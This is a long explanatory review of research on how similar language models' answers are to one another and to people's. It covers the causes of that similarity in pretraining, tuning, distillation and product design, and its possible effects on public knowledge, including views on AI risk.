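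Part of the original result still holds. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the share among different-idea pairs when clustering sorted them, and 3.1 times when Claude did.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often answers share an idea. If every pair that shares an idea scores above 0.8, and 20% of the other pairs do too, then about 52% of pairs must share an idea to reach 61.2% overall. If 32% of the other pairs score above 0.8, the figure is 43%. Some same-idea pairs surely score below 0.8, which would make the true share higher. The estimate is rough because the 61.2% comes from pairs written by one model, while the different-idea pairs mix 43 models. Each model's style may therefore explain some of the difference between their scores.

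But this remaining effect does not show that models repeat themselves more than people do. The full set of same-question pairs includes some that share an idea, and the comparison set excludes those pairs. The full set will therefore score higher whenever some answers share an idea, whether models or people wrote them.

Another of the original measurements has the same gap. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models. If each model's answers formed a separate cluster, the number would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate the number for the opposite extreme, where similarity doesn't depend on which model wrote an answer. A random draw of 50 from the 1,250 answers would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, so it would include 25 × 0.875, or about 22 models. Eight is closer to complete separation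 than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what the number would be for answers from 25 people.

### One dominant image and a long tail

The two groups on the map of time metaphors are mostly an effect of flattening the vectors to two dimensions. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 mostly newer models, flattening kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between vectors. When they kept more dimensions, clustering programs found 4 to 52 groups per topic. On the original researchers' set of answers, the main methods found 4 to 44. A few deliberately coarse settings did return two groups, so the number depends heavily on the method.

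Reading the answers is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other images appeared less often, including a fire, a train and a glacier. The shares total more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors. Of the 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% included a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

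This corrects the original description but doesn't show that the models' answers are more varied, since one image in 80% or 90% of answers is arguably narrower than two clusters. Most of the tail also comes from five of the 15 models, which often offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1%. Similarly, someone who asks how governments should respond to AI may see far more options from a model that lists several than from one that gives only its top choice, even if both models would choose the same one.

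Time is also an extreme example among the 12 topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of sampled answers about time but 23% of those about nature. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might favour the comparison as heavily as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this in a small trial on a crowdsourcing site, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

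### The effective number of ideas

A simple count of ideas treats one that appears once in a thousand answers the same as one that appears 800 times. Researchers therefore often use an effective number, which ecologists developed for counting species. If p is the share of answers that express a given idea, the formula is

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where ln is the natural logarithm, the sum runs over all the ideas, and exp reverses the logarithm. If several ideas are equally common, the result is simply how many there are. If one dominates, it is lower.

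Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot what governments should do about advanced AI, and it gives each person one recommendation. If it recommends licensing developers to 80 of them, funding safety research to 10 and seeking a treaty to 10, the sum is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Recommendations among 100 answers | Effective number | Chance that two random answers match |
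|---|---|---|
| 80 the same, 10 of a second, 10 of a third | 1.9 | 66% |
| 80 the same, 20 that each appear once | 3.0 | 64% |
| Three, equally common | 3.0 | 33% |

The last two rows have the same effective number, but users would experience them very differently. In one, four people in five hear about licensing and the rest hear various other ideas, while in the other, the public is split among three ideas that people could debate. Reports of an effective number should therefore include the share of the most common idea. For the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues report an effective number of 6.2 when they count every comparison, including those in answers that offered several, and 1.9 when they count only the answers that chose one metaphor.

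Because the rarer ideas already turn up occasionally, a better prompt may make them appear more often without retraining the model. Rewording the prompt did make the answers more varied by some measures.

### Counting claims

The largest study of variety in models' answers counts the claims they make and ignores wording. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), led from the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. The researchers asked each system about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and phrased the request in 200 ways, for example by asking for an essay.

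Another language model then broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims. A program put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. This keeps opposite advice in separate groups, because "governments should pause AI development" does not imply that they should not. Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims on each topic with the formula above. They also trimmed the samples so that each captured about the same proportion of the claims its source could produce, since a more varied source takes longer to run out of new claims.

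The researchers also applied this method to the top 40 Google results for each topic. These pages had an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives this shortfall as 18.7%, which is actually how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The real gap is probably larger, because the search results were a less complete sample.

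Most models did much worse than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues estimate that a typical model produces an effective number of about 940 claims per topic when it answers from memory, and about 1,600 when it also gets passages from web pages. Many chatbots now search the web, so their users should see more variety than they would from a model's memory alone, though still less than the pages contain.

Model answers can be less varied than 40 web pages without being worse. The method also counts false and trivial claims, and a good adviser leaves out much of what a search turns up. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages. The comparison describes what a population could come across if its members asked in many different ways or clicked on many links. It doesn't show that one person learns more from the top two search results than from one long answer.

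Variety has increased over time in every model family that Wright and colleagues tested except Qwen, with especially large jumps for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This is compatible with Kauk's finding that newer models give more similar estimates of existential risk, because Wright and colleagues measured how many different claims one model makes about a topic, while Kauk measured how far apart different models' estimates are. A model can make more different claims than its predecessor and still give the same 10% estimate as other models.

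Similarity scores do not show the same improvement. The 15 mostly newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, about the same as the older models in *Artificial Hivemind*. The two studies used different questions, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the growth in claims as proof that the problem is going away.

The information missing from models' answers also varies by country. Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about national figures and events with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English version significantly more for five of eight countries, and they didn't reflect the local version more for any. An aide who asks in English how another country sees the risks of AI may well get English-language writers' view of that country.

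### Which answers are missing

Counting claims measures how varied answers are, but not what they leave out. To measure that, researchers can start with a list of valid answers and check how many a model gives. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) did this with ten models in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. When they asked a model 100 times to write about a famous physicist, it named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, and Einstein most often. Together, the ten models covered between 2% and 24% of the lists for various professions. When asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models repeatedly gave Euclid's, though mathematicians know at least 200.

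Kirsten and colleagues distinguish what a model says by default from what it can say when repeatedly asked for a new answer. In the worst case, the default answers had about a hundredth of the variety found through repeated asking. The distinction is useful because a model that can produce an argument but rarely does needs a better prompt or better training, while an argument missing from its training data has to be supplied in a source.

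Low coverage of Wikipedia's list is not very worrying in itself. Someone who asks for a famous physicist probably wants a household name, and most people would say Einstein too. Coverage is harder to measure for a question such as whether to slow AI development, because there is no agreed list of positions to check against, as there is for physicists. Somebody has to decide which positions are serious enough to include, and people with a stake in the debate will want to influence that decision. Surveys of experts, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers, partly solve this problem because they provide a range of views that specialists hold.

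The study closest to a policy question, *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), compares models before and after the later stages of training, in which companies teach them to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The researchers asked models from eight families for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 phrasings, 50 times each. They sorted the proposals into 48 topics and checked which became more or less common after this training.

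Mentions of renewable energy increased the most. Alternative economic systems, social or political approaches, and nuclear energy came up less often, although a separate group of low-cost commercial models mentioned nuclear energy much more often. A smaller test on poverty and homelessness found a similar change. Universal basic income and retraining became more common, while landlord reform and pension reform became less common.

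Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became about 45 times more likely to appear in answers from large trained models, but the figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If renewable energy appeared in 30% of answers before the later training, its odds were 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of about 19, so the topic would then appear in 95% of answers, about three times as often as before.

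The wording of the request probably explains some of the narrowing. One version asks the model to describe the best concrete solution in a single sentence. A model trained to follow instructions will name one or two practical measures, while one without that training may digress into economic justice and land use before answering. Asking for something "concrete" also favours technology over political change. The trained models might mention the missing topics if they had a page to answer, just as models nearly always chose loss of control when they had to choose a single cause of AI catastrophe. Because the baseline is a model without instruction training, the study cannot show whether the trained models are narrower than people.

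### Comparing models with people

Unlike the other studies, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) includes answers from people to the same questions. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the first, participants list unusual uses for an object such as a fork or a pair of trousers. In the second, they start from a word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. In the third, they name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

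Models from the same company might resemble each other, so the main comparison uses seven models, each from a different developer. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, measured as 1 minus cosine similarity. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of associations | 0.53 | 0.84 |
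| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on all three tests, although individual models were about as original as individual people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third. A single answer can therefore seem inventive even when it closely resembles other models' answers.

The objection to *Artificial Hivemind* is much weaker here because people and models answered the same questions, so a shared subject raises both groups' scores. Models might still look more alike because they format their answers the same way. To check this, Wenger and Kenett adjusted the prompt until the models' answers to the unusual-uses test were about as short as people's, then compared only the one-word answers. The gap between the groups fell from 0.28 to 0.14. Format may therefore explain part of the difference, but a substantial gap remained.

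Wenger and Kenett recruited the 102 people online, and some may have used a chatbot to answer. That would have made the human answers more alike, so the true gap between people and models could be wider. Older answers from people who took the tests in person, before chatbots were common, were roughly as varied.

Wenger and Kenett also compared five versions of Meta's Llama with the seven unrelated models. The average distance was 0.441 among the Llamas and 0.445 among the others, which is not a meaningful difference. On this test, switching to another company's model gave users about as much variety as switching between versions of Llama.

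The study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), is the best evidence so far that models' answers are more alike than people's when the answers are words rather than numbers. But its tests differ from giving advice about AI. Thinking of a new use for a fork takes no special knowledge, and nobody has to defend the answer. On a policy question, people also repeat what they have read, so their answers might vary less than on these tests, and the gap between people and models could be smaller.

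All seven models date from 2024 and, unlike many newer models, answered without reasoning first. This may matter, because Evans (2026) reports in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that models without reasoning produced a narrow set of similar scientific ideas, while reasoning models explored a wider range. In Kauk's data, however, more reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses about existential risk. Reasoning may help a model think of more possibilities without making it any more likely to reach an unusual conclusion. Even the reasoning models Evans tested never proposed unprompted that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely.

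## Why models from different companies give similar answers

In Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests, switching to another company's model gave about as much variety as switching between versions of Llama. The remedy depends on the cause of this similarity. If every company trains on much the same text, a second company's model will rarely supply an argument that the first one missed. Companies could reduce the similarity if it comes from later choices, such as which answers they reward.

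Companies build chatbots in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, producing a base model. In instruction tuning, it learns from example questions with answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. In preference tuning, it learns to produce answers that human or automated raters prefer. Many companies add a stage that rewards correct answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Finally, the company decides how its product will present the answers.

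### Overlapping text

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't measure how much of it overlaps. Jiang and colleagues say this is why the causes of similarity between companies' models are unclear. Heavy overlap would not be surprising, since there is only one public web, but outsiders have to look for evidence of it in the models' answers.

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) asked two small models, one from Microsoft and one from Meta, to list twenty languages, 100 times each. Italian appeared in the lists 508 times and a sign language once, although about 72 million people use sign languages and about 68 million speak Italian. The comparison is slightly unfair because those 72 million people use many different sign languages, but the lists still seem to reflect how much people have written about a language more than how many people use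 it.

Better evidence comes from base models, which have had no tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave three of them the start of a sentence, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, and some compared time to a rubber band or a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, as a chatbot might, each model produced some images much more often than others. The table gives the most common image and its share of 100 completions.

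| Topic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The most common answer is the same across all three models for doubt and for language, and closely related for hope. So some of the similarity between different developers' models exists before tuning. It is far from complete, since the models' answers differ for nostalgia and split for time.

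Fortier and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning could change the metaphor a model uses most for a topic. After they tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, it still compared time to a river most often. When they added one example of the metaphor the model already used most for a topic, that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the added example compared time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers. They had to include five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor before the model adopted it.

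They conclude that tuning brings out and strengthens preferences from pretraining but doesn't introduce new ones. That seems too strong, because real tuning sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an idea seven times. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can make answers either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

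The evidence linking similar answers to overlapping training text is also indirect. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining text, and a preliminary check found that the frequency of an image in such text does not by itself predict which image a model will favour. Recent web pages also contain many chatbot answers, so a base model that produces "Sure! Happy to help." may be imitating ChatGPT. Some of the similarity would then come from other models rather than from what people wrote.

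### How preference tuning sharpens a model's favourites

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference tuning can make a model almost always give an answer that was only slightly more likely than others before tuning, even when raters think the other answers are just as good. The paper also proposes a prompting method to counter this.

Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y before preference tuning, and q(y) the probability afterwards. The reward r(y) is a score for how much raters like the answer. Training looks for a high average reward, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, because a model that chases reward freely can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. The quantity to maximize is

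Σ q(y) [ r(y) − β ln( q(y) / p(y) ) ]

where β sets the size of the penalty. At the best possible q, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This is true only if r(y) − β ln(q(y) / p(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for q gives

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now suppose that raters like familiar text as well as good answers. Zhang and colleagues use ln p(y) as the measure of familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to the kind of text it has often seen. The reward is then

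r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. Because exp(α ln p(y) / β) equals p(y) raised to the power α/β, substituting this reward into the previous formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( u(y) / β )

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to its old probability raised to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The table shows this calculation for three equally good answers that start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

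| Power | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no taste for the familiar) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 (α = β) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 4 (α = 3β) | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The third answer is as good as the first, but raising each answer's probability to the power of 4 and rescaling reduces the third's share from one reply in five to one in 45.

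Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters prefer familiar answers using HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the more familiar answer usually got the higher score for helpfulness. The estimate of α, which measures this preference, was 0.57 when they used one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. In four more collections, the preferred answer was also the more familiar one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those four, so automated raters may share the preference.

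This is fairly direct evidence for the direction of the effect, though equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and familiar text may be easier to follow. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, while the test used the average per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, that gives a power of about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 in the formula would give 6.7. Even a power of 1.06 can have some effect on long answers, since the probabilities of whole texts differ by enormous factors, but the powers of 2 and 4 in the table are not measurements.

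### From one model to many

The formula explains why one model repeats itself, but it explains similarity between companies only if their models start with the same most likely answer. Suppose a second model has the same three probabilities but with the first two answers swapped. Before tuning, the chance that one answer from each model will match is 0.34. At a power of 4 it falls to 0.19, because each model gives its own most likely answer more often. Sharpening therefore makes models more alike on questions like the metaphor for doubt, where the base models already agree, and could make them less alike on nostalgia.

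Raters can also create agreement where there was none. If they prefer one answer by 0.2 points of reward and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies that answer's odds relative to each alternative by exp(2), or about 7.4. Models from any company whose raters share the preference will shift in the same direction. Peter and colleagues provide some evidence of a shared shift, since the gains and losses they found among climate solutions were averages across eight model families. But they compared models only before and after all tuning, so their results can't separate the effect of raters from the effect of the example answers used in instruction tuning.

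That requires a model whose developer releases a copy after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI releases in this way, and compares a "Think" version, which reasons before it answers, with an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 kinds of task.

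| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference tuning | −4% | −23% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Preference tuning clearly reduced the variety of answers in one version but had almost no effect in the other, which had little variety left to lose. Instruction tuning reduced variety more in both. Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3 and another open model family, where answers were already very similar after instruction tuning and became only slightly more so in later stages. Preference tuning is therefore not the main cause in these models, although it has the neatest theory behind it.

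Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because base models ramble and make mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the tuned models' stories were 63% less varied.

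The task closest to questions about AI policy is PRISM, a set of conversations that include contested topics. On PRISM, the Think version lost 78% of its variety. By a separate measure, its answers still often contradicted each other, more than the Instruct version's did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the Think version was expressing a range of positions or was just inconsistent.

### What this implies for answers about AI's future

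No one seems to have published data on how much models learn from each text about AI's future. A few polls and essays probably account for a large share of what they learn on the subject, because journalists and bloggers keep quoting the same figures, such as the medians of 5% and 10% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A model can be trained on thousands of articles that repeat one of those numbers without learning that they all got it from the same survey.

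Suppose that after pretraining a model would put existential risk at 10% in four replies out of ten, at 5% in three, at 20% in two and at 50% in one. These numbers are invented, but they roughly resemble a debate with a popular middle and a serious minority. Raising each share to the power of 4 and rescaling so they sum to 100% gives 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%. The answer of 50% falls from one reply in ten to about one in 350, although no new evidence against it has appeared.

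Questions about the future of AI are especially prone to sharpening. Raters can check a solution to an equation but not an estimate of existential risk, so the more familiar estimate has an advantage. But raters may also reward answers that describe a range of opinion, which would counteract sharpening whenever a user doesn't insist on a single figure.

Kauk's results fit this account in part. The models' estimates cluster around 10%, a much-quoted number, Chinese and American models give similar estimates, and few of the models' explanations mention a survey. But shared text does not explain why expensive models give estimates nearly twice as high as cheap ones, and the same model's repeated answers vary a good deal. Putting Kauk's question to base models would be a simple test. If their estimates already cluster around 10%, the text is responsible, and if they range as widely as the researchers'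 estimates, tuning is responsible.

### Training on other models' outputs

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing model, which is much cheaper than paying people to write them. This is called distillation. Developers of open models publish their training recipes, which provide direct evidence of the practice. The Think version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version then learned from answers from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's models also judged some of the answer pairs used in its preference tuning. A user who consults Olmo for an independent opinion therefore gets answers shaped partly by models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

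Karouzos and colleagues think the small number of teachers explains why the Think version lost so much variety at the first stage. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and, on the median task, regained 40% of the lost variety after training on more mixed sources. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of training examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they contain long chains of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

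It is much less certain how far distillation makes different companies' models resemble each other. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety only within each model and did not compare Olmo's answers with its teachers'. Jiang and colleagues, who list contamination from synthetic data as a possible cause, noticed that models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen tend to be unusually similar even to other developers' models. This could be because many developers trained on those models' outputs or because those models give the most conventional answers. An obvious test of distillation's effect would be to tune copies of one base model on different teachers' outputs, then check whether each copy resembles its own teacher more than the other teachers.

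*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites research in which repeatedly training a model on its own outputs could improve it, but also progressively narrowed its range of behaviour.

### Products that show one answer

A search engine returns a page of links, while a chatbot usually returns one reply. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, and 1,000 people each ask once, about 870 see the first answer and 20 see the third. If the product listed all three, all 1,000 would see the third. Showing only one reply therefore makes what users read more similar without changing what the model can produce.

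Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for many states with a probability for each, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a public collection of web text. The model could still give the less common answers, but rarely did when asked in the usual way.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is, can add to the effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before the model picks a word, as a power of 2 does in the formula above. Companies rarely say what settings their apps use, so the evidence on real products is indirect. The effect should be weaker when a chatbot writes several paragraphs and lists options without being asked, as many now do.

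### When models learn from text written with models

Models can also influence the writing that later models learn from. People draft articles with chatbots and publish them online, and the next models train on them. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so these articles can affect their answers without any further training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in simulations that a model's answers became less varied when it retrieved documents it had written earlier.

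Software that detects AI-written text would not break this loop. *RAG Collapse* gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. The list still comes from the model even though a person wrote the prose. The same thing would happen if a reporter asked a chatbot which risks from AI matter most and carefully wrote up the answer. Journalists who all relied on Google's top results created a similar problem before chatbots existed, though each article cost more to produce.

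Laboratory experiments have shown that models trained only on other models' output lose rare material first. In one by Shumailov and colleagues, which Peterson reproduces, each new version of a small model learned from text written by the version before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth version produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The early loss of rare material is the more realistic worry, because developers would notice such obvious nonsense. Later research found that mixing in enough human writing can preserve the full range of material under some conditions.

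Peterson instead asks what happens to people. His model of "knowledge collapse" represents all knowledge as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people chooses to pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample drawn only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, or do nothing. They use earlier rounds to judge what each source is worth. Public knowledge is an estimate built from the latest 100 samples.

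Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI cost the same as other sources, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. The paper describes the last result as 3.2 times further from the truth than the equal-cost result, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

These results are simulated, and much of what they show follows from the assumptions. The AI leaves out more than 40% of the distribution by design. When Peterson let it cover two standard deviations, the harm was minimal. The decline also continues steadily only if each new generation assumes that what the public currently knows is all there is to know. Otherwise, the tails shrink to a certain point and stop.

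For existential risk, the AI's cut-off is less extreme than it sounds. Applied to the surveyed researchers' answers, it would still allow estimates from zero to about 33%, a much wider range than the one that covers nine in ten of Kauk's models. The comparison is rough because the researchers' answers are not bell-shaped. But Wright and colleagues found GPT-5's answers only about 16% less varied than a set of search results, so a cut-off this severe would be wrong for many ordinary topics.

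In Peterson's model, people can prevent knowledge from narrowing if they learn quickly that unusual knowledge is valuable. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* summarizes a related result from Collins and colleagues (2026), who simulated people who could copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. Easy copying left the population no better off overall, unless people could go back and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. Both remedies depend on people finding out that an answer was poor, which seldom happens soon with forecasts about AI. If the two models are right, they should therefore apply to the future of AI more than to most subjects.

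*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* raises a similar concern using a theoretical economic model. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows, but they do less of this work when an AI gives them a recommendation. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model, with a tipping point below which learning and shared knowledge can decline together. It also describes a surprising result, that moderately accurate AI can be better for society than very accurate AI.

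*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the central result of this kind of model depends on how much people reduce their effort as AI improves, which nobody has measured for the model. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend. The objection does not refute the basic mechanism, since people may still contribute less to shared knowledge than would be good for everyone.

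### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feedback between people and language models could lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same number. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of it. The people don't talk to each other, but the AI learns from everyone's current estimate, and everyone then updates on the AI's answer.

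The trouble is double counting. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains that person's own earlier opinion. If λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives each person and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI, then one trip around the loop multiplies the recycled certainty by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the number of people multiplied by both weights is greater than 1, the recycled certainty grows exponentially, while real evidence comes in at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything that people measure later, and the group never reaches the truth. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches it. With 100 people, the product is 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 4 when both are 0.2.

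Qiu and colleagues consider this condition easy to meet, but that depends on the AI counting 100 opinions as 100 separate pieces of evidence. If it averaged them, each person's weight would be 1/100, and the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out other forces, such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems don't acquire from people.

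The paper's simulations use language models instead of equations. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played members of the public, with opinions taken from Reddit debates, such as one on whether population decline will be good for young people. Another copy played an expert who only summarized the public's opinions, though the public didn't know this. Over 200 rounds, the opinions in all four debates gathered near one end of the scale. The experiment is weak evidence that real people would do the same, because the public and the expert were the same small model, the public was told how far to trust the expert, and no new facts were introduced.

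The only observations of real people come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that also supplied the questions for *Artificial Hivemind*. It covers about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion that users mentioned. They expected this variety to fall over time, and faster after the chatbot switched to a newer version of GPT trained on more recent human data.

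Support for the first prediction was mixed, as variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The second prediction had more support. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could study, and most gradual social changes would not produce a sudden bend on those dates. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

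Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which is fair. It covers only three version changes, and a new version may change what people use a chatbot for. The data also record what users typed, which is a poor guide to what they believe. People who start using ChatGPT mainly for a few routine tasks will mention fewer political ideas even if their opinions haven't changed.

### Shared and personalized assistants

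*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who compromise between their own preferred style and an assistant's. Suppose one writer would naturally hedge 10% of sentences and another 50%, while the assistant hedges 40%. If both writers give the assistant's style a weight of 0.6, the first hedges 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28% of sentences and the second 44%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 16.

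If the assistant then retrains on what the two writers produce, it drifts to 30%, the average of their natural styles. The writers end up at 22% and 38%, still 16 points apart. In this model, sharing an assistant makes the writers more alike, and retraining it only changes the style they move towards. The result differs from Peterson's because this model assumes that writers never lose their own preferences, while in Peterson's each new generation knows only what the last one passed on.

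Thejaswi and colleagues find that when each writer has a personalized assistant that learns partly from that writer, differences can persist among the writers and among the assistants. These results come from proofs and from simulations with invented data, and they concern style, not ideas. They may also apply to opinions on topics where people hold firm views, but most people have no settled view on how to regulate advanced AI.

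Personalization could also keep a population disagreeing about AI while making each person more certain than the evidence allows. In the lock-in model, an assistant with a single user recycles only that user's opinion, so the loop reinforces itself only if λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, which requires far more trust than a loop with 100 people does. But Qiu and colleagues point out that if trust is that high, personalization just replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

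## How a model's answer moves one person's judgement

Suppose someone who puts existential risk from AI at 30% asks a chatbot, reads "about 10%" and settles on 20%. This could be anchoring, since a number can shift a person's estimate even if it carries no information. It could be ordinary learning, if the person thinks a system trained on so much writing probably knows more than they do. Or the person may have found an argument in the answer persuasive, for example that companies would notice a dangerous system in time to shut it down.

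The person ends up at 20% in every case, but only some of these cases are a problem. A stray number shouldn't change anyone's views on policy, whereas learning from a good source is the reason to ask for advice. An argument can rest on bad premises, but the person can at least examine them.

### How experiments tell the routes apart

To isolate anchoring, researchers show people a number that gives no information about the answer. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes a 1974 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

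Moving towards a chatbot's answer isn't necessarily a bias, because the answer, unlike a random number, can be informative. Collins makes this objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people used an AI model to help predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate and picked practice examples to match. In the test, they reversed some of its predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%, and treated following the wrong predictions as "anchoring bias". But participants who believed the 85% figure had good reason to follow them. In a second experiment, whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

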